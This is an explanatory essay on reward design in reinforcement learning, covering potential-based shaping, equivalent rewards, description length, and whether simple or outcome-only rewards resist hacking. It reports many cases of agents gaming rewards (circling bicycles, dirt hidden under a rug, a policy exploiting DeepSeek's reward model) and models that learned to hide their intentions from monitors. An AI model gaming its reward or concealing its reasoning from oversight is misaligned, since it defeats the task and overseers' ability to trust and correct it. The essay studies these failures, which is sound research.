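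*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) centres on this distinction. In classical learning theory, theorems connect the simplicity of a class with good generalization. Some newer explanations of why neural networks generalize rely instead on properties of a single trained model, such as small weights or a short description. The paper argues that no theorem connects these properties with generalization, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle. The same objection applies to concluding that a trained reward model will score unfamiliar behaviour correctly because it is simple.

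### Sparse and dense rewards with the same best policies

The shaping term in (b) changes the reward for almost every step. It adds between 0.01 and 0.1 for a step to the right, subtracts between 0.11 and 0.2 for a step to the left, and subtracts up to 0.1 for standing still. Yet (a) and (b) have the same optimal policies.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential Φ. Their proof, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out step by step, uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it. Subtracting Φ from both sides turns the equation for the original reward into the equation for the shaped one. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use a shorter argument that adds up the shaping terms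 along a path. If the robot visits cells s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping terms over T steps are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum therefore telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

For a robot that moves from cell 0 to cell 3, the three shaping rewards are 0.1, 0.0889 and 0.0778. Discounted, they add up to 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.063 = 0.243, which equals 0.9³ · 3/9. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The policy does not choose the starting cell, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

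A robot starting in cell 0 therefore gets exactly the same return under (a) and (b), whatever it does. If it walks straight to cell 9, it collects 0.387 in shaping rewards on the way, then loses 0.1 per step for standing there, which adds up to 0.387 after discounting. Pacing does not help either, because moving from cell 4 to cell 5 and back loses 0.0844 in shaping rewards, the same as standing still in cell 4 for two steps.

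The result covers every policy, because shaping lowers each policy's value from a given state by the same Φ. Rewards (a) and (b) therefore rank all policies identically, so for any true reward, either both are hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues or neither is. Their difference in sparsity, 2 steps against 27, doesn't affect whether a high-scoring bad policy exists.

It does affect training. A robot that starts in cell 0 and picks its actions at random needs 135 steps on average to reach cell 9 and earn its first reward under (a), whereas (b) rewards its first step to the right. Klassen's slides mention a potential that would make learning easier still, the value of the best policy from each state. In the corridor, that potential gives a reward of zero to each of the ten best steps and a negative reward to the other 18, so the robot would only have to avoid immediate losses. This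 third reward function ranks policies the same way, but has 18 nonzero steps.

Shaping does not guarantee faster learning, however. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task with lava, where the potential rises towards zero as the agent approaches the goal and becomes zero when the episode ends. Halfway to the goal, an ordinary step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, but a step into the lava earns 0.5 because dying sets the potential to zero. Over whole episodes from the same start, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so only the task reward separates them. An equivalent reward could therefore still mislead an agent that has not yet learned to look far ahead.

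The guarantee depends on the reset to zero. In episodes of finite length, the last potential remains in the sum, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Suppose the robot starts in cell 0 and the episode stops after five steps. No policy can reach cell 9, so (a) gives every policy zero, but (b) gives a robot that keeps moving right 0.33. If an episode instead ends on arrival in cell 9, setting Φ to zero there restores the guarantee, and the last step then earns 1 − 8/9 = 0.11.

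Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form may change the best policy. Jenner and colleagues showed that knowing part of the environment often doesn't make other forms safe. For example, a designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, still has to use a potential to be sure of preserving the best policy. A bonus for progress with no matching penalty for moving back lacks this form, and agents have exploited such bonuses.

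Potentials can also change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* reports that the guarantee still holds when they do. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compared twelve families of methods that adapt rewards as the agent learns, and considers it unresolved how the speed of adaptation relates to the stability of learning.

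Potential-based shaping preserves the policies that score best under the original reward, even when those policies are bad. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells, where an agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward was faulty from the start because it counted cells that did not look dirty, including those where the dirt was hidden. So few cells mattered that random exploration gave the agent too little signal to learn from, so Osei added a potential based on distance. With this denser reward, the agent learned to score 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy, but it delivered no dirt to the bin.

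### The sparsest equivalent and the smoothest

If many rewards rank policies identically, a person checking a reward function can choose the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, automated this choice. Their method starts from any reward function that a program can evaluate, including a neural network, and searches over potentials for the equivalent reward with the lowest cost. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts the potential in small steps that reduce the cost. They tried two main costs:

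- sparsity cost = average of |r(step)| over steps
- smoothness cost = average of |r(step) − r(next step)| over pairs of successive steps

They also tried a logarithmic version of each, replacing |x| with log(1 + |x|).

In the corridor, the two costs are lowest for different rewards. Among all rewards equivalent to (b), (a) has the lowest sparsity cost, with an average absolute reward of 0.07 against 0.15 for (b). Setting the potential to −0.5 in cell 9 and to 0 everywhere else gives a smoother equivalent reward, with 0.55 for entering cell 9, 1.05 for staying there and 0.5 for leaving it. This reward has three nonzero steps instead of two, but its average change between successive steps is 0.041, against 0.063 for (a). It is probably harder to read, since rewarding the robot for leaving its goal looks like a mistake.

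Smoothness also doesn't depend on where zero lies. A reward of 0 in cell 9 and −1 everywhere else is as smooth as (a) and equivalent to it, but 26 of the 28 steps have a nonzero reward. Jenner and colleagues proved that a further criterion, the smallest sum of squared rewards, selects exactly one reward from each set of equivalents. In the corridor it doesn't select (a) either, because (a) has a sum of 2 and the odd reward with a bonus for leaving has a sum of 1.66.

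Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid. One reward gave 1 on a single goal square, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both with shaping terms, some based on distance and some random. With either the sparsity cost or the smoothness cost, the method recovered something close to the original, even for the path reward, which was not sparse. On mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost on learned rewards.

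Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the grid from simulated preferences and from expert demonstrations. After processing, the preference-trained models still looked very noisy, and the demonstration-trained models were even further from the original reward. In mountain car, processing made the learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise. Jenner and Gleave concluded that this noise probably reflected real errors in the learned models, because the same method removed the shaping from hand-written mountain-car rewards and left no noise. The search is therefore useful for auditing, since removing complexity that cannot affect the ranking of policies makes it easier to see some of the complexity that can affect it.

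They judged the results from plots and did not test readers. They describe each cost as sufficient but not necessary for interpretability. For example, a dense reward with two values, one for each half of a room, can be clear. They also suggest showing people several equivalent rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) measures interpretability by sparseness, but treats interpretability as separate from invariance (keeping the best policies) and informativeness (helping the agent learn quickly). The corridor example supports that separation, since (a) and (b) match on invariance but differ on interpretability and informativeness.

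### A hash with one free parameter

Reward (d) has one term and one free parameter, the seed, yet its class has the highest capacity possible on ten cells. There are 1,024 ways to mark ten cells with 0 or 1, and 2⁶⁴ seeds. With a good hash function, about 2⁵⁴ seeds produce each marking, so a designer who tries seeds at random will find one for any wanted marking after about 1,024 attempts.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, stores a dataset in the digits of a single parameter, as the class of sine rewards does. The resulting formula can reproduce any dataset, including drawings of animals and a voice recording, but Boué points out that it has learned nothing and cannot be expected to predict new data. The seed in (d) is limited in what it can fit because its length is fixed. In a corridor of 100 cells, the seeds could produce at most one in 69 billion of the possible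 markings.

Counting parameters misses this because the count depends on how someone writes the class. A designer could replace the seed with a list of ten bits. The new class would have ten parameters, but on ten cells it would contain the same functions and so have the same capacity. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes this independence from notation as an advantage of capacity over measures of single hypotheses.

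The written form also explains why (d) is short and unreadable. A Python program that calls the standard hash function SHA-256, with the seed written out, takes about 660 bits, and predicting a single reward by hand would take 64 rounds of arithmetic. But the ten rewards fit into one number, 397, whose binary digits mark the cells where the reward is 1. The program `lambda t:397>>t&1` reads them off, which gives the bound of 136 bits in the table. A reader could understand the same function at once from the sentence "the reward is 1 in cells 0, 2, 3, 7 and 8". For a corridor of a million cells, there would probably be no such short sentence, and the hash program would be the shortest known description.

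### Whether the judge counts

The sentence in (g) has 61 characters, or 488 bits, which makes it slightly longer than the price list. Including the judge, a language model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, adds about 112 billion bits and makes (g) by far the longest of the seven.

Shaw and colleagues describe a theoretical construction with a similar division inside a single network. Extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program, and the remaining weights interpret it. In (g), the sentence corresponds to the program and the judge to the interpreter. A designer comparing two sentences graded by the same judge can leave the judge out, because it adds the same complexity to both. The judge has to be counted when comparing a sentence with a formula, because the formula runs without it.

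Leaving the judge out also makes the measure easy to manipulate. A designer could train a judge to apply any scoring rule when it receives the prompt "0", and then report a one-character reward. This would be a working version of the contrived language Armstrong and Mindermann warn about.

Readability also depends on the judge, because a person who reads only the sentence can't tell which reward the robot will get. Cell 0 is also an end of the corridor, and the wording leaves open whether a step towards cell 9 deserves partial credit. (g) could be as sparse as (a) if the judge gives no partial credit, or as dense as (b) if it does, but without any guarantee that the extra credit comes from a potential.

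A measure of simplicity used to assess exploitability has to include the judge, because the robot's score depends on both the sentence and the judge, and a policy can gain from the judge's mistakes even when the sentence has none. Measuring the sentence alone is right for estimating how much a designer has to write or revise.

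## The case that simple rewards are harder to exploit

Many researchers who train AI agents advise designers to reward only the final result and to check it with a short program. Training optimizes every part of a reward function, so a bonus for progress or for good-looking intermediate steps gives the agent another way to raise its score without doing the task.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, says that each component added to speed up learning gives the policy "a new surface" to exploit. It argues that sparse rewards resist hacking "precisely because they offer fewer degrees of freedom". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) traces this concern to a 1998 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals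 "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal".

Yang and colleagues offer no experiment or proof for their statement, but it is plausible when the reward is a weighted sum. Suppose each term independently has a 5 percent chance of containing a loophole that earns more reward than doing the task as intended. One loophole is enough, because the policy can neglect the other terms. The chance that the reward is exploitable is then 5 percent with one term, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten. These figures are invented, and real terms are rarely independent.

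The argument assumes that the terms are added up. If the reward is instead the lowest of several scores, as Amodei and colleagues suggested, a policy has to exploit all of them at once, and extra scores make that harder. Yang and colleagues describe a case where this difference mattered, involving process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found that summing the scores of future steps was a primary cause of hacking. Using the lowest future score instead reduced the problem substantially.

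### Bonuses for progress

In the best-known historical case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal by accident, so a reward for arrival alone would have taught it very little. They added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles because the reward function had no penalty for riding away, as the reading notes *reward shaping* (2021) explain.

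Suppose the bonus is 1 point per metre of progress and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 10 metres across brings the bicycle about 10 metres closer during half of each lap and takes it away again during the other half, so each lap earns about 10 points. After 100 laps, the circling agent has earned about as much as one that reached the goal, and it can keep going. Subtracting a point for every metre lost would reduce each lap's total to zero. Potential-based shaping uses this idea, and Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that were not potential-based.

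*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) retells other examples. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. Agents given a bonus for visiting places where they could not predict what would happen next got stuck in front of a screen flashing random images.

People retell these cases because they went wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an added term does harm. Not all of them involve an added term, either. In the boat race CoastRunners, the agent's reward had only one term, the game's score for hitting targets. The boat and bicycle agents were both rewarded for a means to the goal, and could collect that reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

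### A bonus that traps the best policy

Marklund and colleagues built a small model to show how slight such an error can be. They use "terminal goal" for something people want for its own sake, and "instrumental goal" for a step towards it. Their model has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "Move" leads to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise has no effect. "Stay" keeps the agent here. |
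| Instrumental goal | −1 | "Move" leads to the terminal goal. "Stay" keeps the agent here. |
| Terminal goal | M | The agent returns to the common state. |

M is large and ε is small, so the terminal goal is valuable but the agent can't reach it often. A policy's score is its average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting.

Under the true reward, the best policy always moves. It spends 1/ε steps on average in the common state, one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and then starts again. Each round earns M − 1 over 1/ε + 2 steps, which gives an average of

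ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst possible policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward b instead of −1. An agent that stays there earns b on every step. An agent that always moves earns b + M per round, or ε(b + M)/(1 + 2ε) per step. For a positive b, staying is therefore better under the proxy whenever

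b > εM / (1 + ε)

In the example, this threshold is 0.99. Marklund and colleagues use b = M/20, which here is 5. Staying earns 5 per step, whereas always moving earns an average of 105/102 = 1.03. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true reward is the worst possible. The terminal goal's reward is twenty times as large, but the agent can collect it only about once every 102 steps. With b = M/20, staying is the best policy under the proxy for any ε below 1/19, however large M is.

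An error below the threshold does no harm. For example, raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 0.5 leaves the best policy unchanged. A small bonus is dangerous here because the agent can collect it on every step but the real reward only rarely.

The general theorem concerns proxies that mix up a state's reward with its value, meaning how good the future looks from that state. Marklund and colleagues write V* for the value under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. They say that a proxy conflates the two to degree β if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

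(1 − β) · r + β · V*

where r is the true reward. In the example, if the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of 99.0 and the instrumental goal 97.1, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step away from the payoff. Mixing in just over 2 percent of the value is enough to push the instrumental goal's reward above the threshold. The theorem states that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

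Such mixing can come from people's preferences. Someone choosing between two short stretches of behaviour may prefer the one that ends closer to the goal. A common method of reward learning assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within each stretch. If people compare single steps from the same state in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. In the three-state model with ε = 0.01, this reward produces the trap for any M above about 1.01. So a reward model can contain bonuses for instrumental goals even if no designer added them.

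Marklund and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Completing the level ended the game, but the learned reward also favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state model, but they expect similar failures wherever agents can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in states that lead to them and give much less reward than average. They leave proving this for more complex environments to future work.

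The model supports rewarding only results, because a proxy that gives M at the terminal goal and 0 elsewhere has the same best policy as the true reward, even though it ignores the true penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal. But counting nonzero states would not have revealed the faulty proxy, because the faulty proxy and the true reward are both nonzero in two of the three states.

### DeepSeek's choice of rules

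DeepSeek followed this advice when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided neural reward models, whether they judge the final answer or the steps, because they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining them would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the training process.

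DeepSeek tried scoring individual reasoning steps but dropped the idea, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. The company also concluded that using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the policy learns to write incorrect steps that the reward model rates as correct.

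The rule-based reward withstood a lot of optimization. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, scoring about 5.3 million answers, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. By contrast, DeepSeek trained only briefly on its preference-based rewards, because longer training risked hacking. The comparison is not controlled, because the hacking that DeepSeek documents came from a reward model for helpfulness, which judged general questions that no simple program could check. Also, only final answers are marked on the AIME, so the rise in accuracy does not show whether the reasoning behind correct answers was sound.

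The format reward is also an added component, but it seems to have done no harm, probably because a policy can earn it only once per answer and can do so without losing accuracy. The bicycle agent could collect its bonus without limit, and doing so kept it away from the goal. That difference seems to matter more than the number of terms in the reward.

DeepSeek limits its claim to tasks whose results can be checked reliably. It says that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and calls scaling up pure reinforcement learning on them an open challenge. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the reinforcement learning researcher Emma Jordan similarly says that human reading preferences are subjective, so they suit reward-based training less well than mathematics and code do.

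### Three measures in one argument

Defenders of this position use "simple" for rewards that have few terms, rewards that are sparse in time, and checkers with low capacity. A rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer is simple by all three measures, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. But the rewards discussed so far show that a reward can be simple by one measure and not by another.

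| Reward | Terms | When the agent earns it | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mathematics reward | 2 | once, at the end | fixed rules |
| DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model | 1 | once, at the end | large neural network |
| Bicycle, arrival plus progress | 2 | on many steps | fixed rules |
| Boat race, points for targets | 1 | on many steps | fixed rules |

The helpfulness reward model gives one score to each finished answer, so it is as simple as possible by the number of terms and by sparsity in time. But it has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on a base model with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's policy hacked it. DeepSeek's case against neural reward models is therefore about capacity. The bicycle's progress bonus is dense in time, but a short formula for distance can compute it. Nobody had to fit that formula to data, so the bonus's failure is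 evidence about dense rewards and not about neural networks.

Low capacity also doesn't guarantee that a reward function is correct. A class that contains only one hand-written program has a VC dimension of 0. That program can't pick up accidental patterns from training data, as a reward model might if it learned to favour long answers, but its author can still have written the wrong rule. For example, the program could be a dirt detector that can't detect dirt under a rug.

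A short checker can also apply many rules. "Pass every test" is one term, and the code that runs the tests may be a few lines long, but the test suite may hold thousands of cases, each a rule about one input. The checker is short only if its description length leaves out the tests and the compiler. Extra tests usually make cheating harder, because a program has to pass all of them. So the warning that each added component creates a new surface to exploit is wrong here, for the same reason that it is wrong when the reward is the lowest of several scores.

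### What happens on the way to the result

A sparse reward has "fewer degrees of freedom," but it gives the policy more freedom, because the policy can do anything on the way to a result that passes the check. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards can produce models that are right for the wrong reasons, which they say undermines safety and explainability.

The three-state model shows the problem if the penalty at the instrumental goal rises from 1 to 150 while M stays at 100. The best policy under the true reward is then to stay in the common state and earn 0. A reward for the terminal goal alone still makes the agent go round, with a true loss of 50 per round, or 0.49 per step. Leaving out the penalty was harmless before only because it was small.

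In a milder, real example, R1-Zero's reward did not constrain the content of the model's reasoning, which was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that designers should leave the reward alone and use constraints or monitoring to control how the agent reaches the outcome. A constraint can be stronger than a penalty. Suppose the office robot loses 0.5 for knocking over a cup and earns 1 for wiping up the spill one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it still gains 0.4 each time. If the robot's controller blocks the movement that knocks over cups, the robot can't make this gain. Yang and colleagues describe similar controls for language models, such as constrained decoding. It blocks any token that would break a required grammar, so the model doesn't have to learn correct syntax from the reward.

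The boundary between constraints and reward terms is not always clear. LEASH treats answer length as a constraint, but enforces it with a penalty that grows when answers exceed the target length and shrinks when they are shorter, so the policy is trained with an extra reward term whose weight keeps changing. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer above a length limit. This works like multiplying the correctness reward by 1 if the answer is within the limit and by 0 if it isn't, so a short wrong answer still earns nothing.

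Making other rewards conditional on correctness follows the same logic. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends this after a reward with several objectives gets hacked. However, removing too many rewards can make training fail. Training of Verma's search agent collapsed when the only reward was an accuracy score, but not when there were several rewards.

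DeepSeek also used more than constraints. To stop its model from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent and left math scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people found the output easier to read.

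To write constraints, designers must know in advance which means are unacceptable. A rule against knocking over cups does not protect a vase. Monitoring can catch some things that nobody anticipated, but it works best if its findings are not used in the reward. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models that were heavily penalized for bad reasoning learned to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text.

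Someone still has to act on what a monitor finds, for example by repairing a faulty test or abandoning a training run. If designers discard every run that the monitor flags and try again, they select for policies that get past the monitor. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from putting the monitor in the reward, since designers might choose among ten runs, whereas R1-Zero's reward scored millions of answers.

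## The case that simple rewards leave out what people want

A reward based only on the final result gives no weight to anything else that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares designers who write incomplete rewards to King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing a reward that omits even one thing people value can make them arbitrarily worse off. In this argument, a simple reward is one with few terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion using description length, arguing that human values are too complicated for any short program to capture.

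### What happens to the things a reward omits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People's utility U, which serves as the true reward, rises with every attribute. The proxy reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those.

Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world gradually, passes only through possible states, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can. The designers know nothing else about its path.

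Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This may do little harm if the floors are tolerable. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which low enough floors guarantee harm. For every level of utility u, such as today's, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, any change to the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough. When this holds, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that optimization eventually brings true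 utility down to u or below. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the possible states with utility of at least u, which exists because the set of such states is compact. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one in the proxy, provided the floor allows it. The new state scores higher on the proxy than any state with utility of at least u, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy must end up in a state with utility below u, whatever algorithm it uses.

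The compactness condition can fail. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is their sum, and the only limit is that the sum can't exceed 10. A robot rewarded for the first attribute can raise it forever while lowering the second by the same amount, and utility stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule this out. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

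which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. Compactness follows if U and C are both sums of separate functions of each attribute, the cost of raising an attribute never falls below some positive rate, and each sensitivity never increases as its attribute grows and tends towards zero.

### A news feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper's plots, true utility rises, levels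 off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

The paper gives no floors or starting values for this example. The following calculation is not from the paper. It sets every floor at zero, gives the rewarded attributes equal weight, and starts the four attributes at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a utility of 16. Optimizing J attributes then splits the whole budget equally among them. Each reaches 10/√J, so the final utility is

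J · 10/√J = 10 · √J

That gives a utility of 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. The starting utility was 16, so rewarding one or two attributes leaves people worse off, while rewarding three leaves them better off.

The loss of utility comes late, while the proxy score rises throughout. The starting values use only 80 of the 100 units, so a robot rewarded for ad revenue and engagement quality can first raise both from 2 to 3.7 without lowering anything, which brings utility to 19.5. If it then lowers diversity and well-being together, it passes through the best possible state, with all four attributes at 5 and a utility of 20. Utility is back to its starting value of 16 when ad revenue and engagement quality reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, and it ends at 14.1.

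Floors below zero require a different constraint. Squaring makes −2 as expensive as 2, so the robot would gain nothing by pushing diversity below zero, whereas the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Suppose instead that a negative attribute counts towards the budget at its own value, so that lowering diversity to −2 frees 2 units. The final utilities are then as follows:

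| Attributes in the reward | Floor of 0 | Floor of −2 | Floor of −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.3 | −280.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 10.4 | −175.5 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 15.5 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With a floor of −2, even rewarding three of the four attributes leaves utility below 16. Adding attributes to the reward helps in every column, but when the floors are low enough, only a complete reward avoids a loss. The result also depends on the starting point. If the four attributes had started at 1, 1, 3 and 3, for a utility of 8, rewarding one of them with floors at zero would have increased utility.

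Wrong weights reduce utility much less here than omitted attributes do. If the designers include all four attributes but set two weights 10 percent too high and two 10 percent too low, the final utility is 19.9 out of 20.

So the important measure in this model is how many of the attributes the reward covers. The number of terms matches it only if each term measures a different attribute. For example, a reward with 50 terms that all measure ad revenue in some way covers only one of the four attributes.

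The model also favors long rewards by assuming that the proxy measures every included attribute perfectly, so adding community well-being can only help. Real designers would have to measure well-being with a survey or a classifier, and a policy might find ways to raise that score without improving well-being, as the bicycle agent did with its bonus for progress. The model shows how much harm omitting an attribute can do, but not whether measuring it poorly would be worse.

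### Changing a short reward over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it impractical for designers to list everything people value. They show that a short reward can work if something else protects the attributes it omits.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If it had to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it could raise ad revenue and engagement quality to at most 3.7 each, for a utility of 19.5. Any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in true utility. But the robot would need to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

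People can also change the reward as the robot works. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a rewarded one. If people reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, they are certain to gain as long as the state doesn't move far before they reconsider the reward.

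In the news feed, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.25 for ad revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for the other two attributes. Rewarding revenue and engagement is therefore the right choice only until all four attributes reach 5. Combining both methods reaches the best state. This means rewarding the most and the least sensitive attribute at each stage and holding the others fixed.

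A reward with two terms is therefore enough in this model if people keep changing which two terms it uses. DeepSeek made this kind of revision when it added a reward for consistent language after R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese. The method works only if people notice the damage in time and can still change the reward.

### Human values as a long program

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky makes an argument that doesn't need a list of attributes or a limit on resources. He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which produces any outcome its user can specify. A man in a wheelchair wants it to save his mother from a burning building. The device does not understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which increases the distance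 as he specified.

He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each repair excludes one bad outcome and leaves others, because he cares about her health, her state of mind, the other people in the building and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He accepts that a finite program could describe all the judgements a person would make, but he expects it to be long.

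Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others, turns this into a general thesis: "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". It also states the thesis in terms of description length: "The things we want AIs to want are complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense". The thesis is about an AI that has to act well "without further looking at humans". An AI that learns from labelled examples, or asks people when an instruction is ambiguous, would be what Yudkowsky calls a meta solution, so the thesis does not rule out a short program that learns what people want.

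The entry supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These often go together in ordinary life, since giving people more freedom tends to make them happier. But a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for the most effective way to produce it, and might fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure, leaving them no freedom.

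Even one item on the list may take a lot of explaining. Suppose a user asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes small learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after a second correction it proposes a person in a simulated world. The user then has to explain why relationships should be real, and after that what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds information the earlier ones did not contain.

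Arbital contrasts this with learning facts, where a few general principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, work on very different problems. Human brains evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet people used them to discover general relativity. If no such principles exist for values, an AI that handles many moral problems well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

Arbital also argues from the fact that most long strings, like most reward tables, can hardly be compressed. This is not strong evidence that human values are hard to compress, because they weren't picked at random from all possible strings. Evolution and culture produced them, and products of evolution and culture, such as genomes and books, often contain patterns that a program can compress. Arbital also acknowledges that no single demonstration rules out every proposed simplification.

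Description length also ignores how long a program takes to run, so Arbital makes an exception. A fairly short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. This would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and would create and discard around a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis is therefore only that no short specification works with methods that are practical and morally acceptable. It could be true even if human values had a low Kolmogorov complexity.

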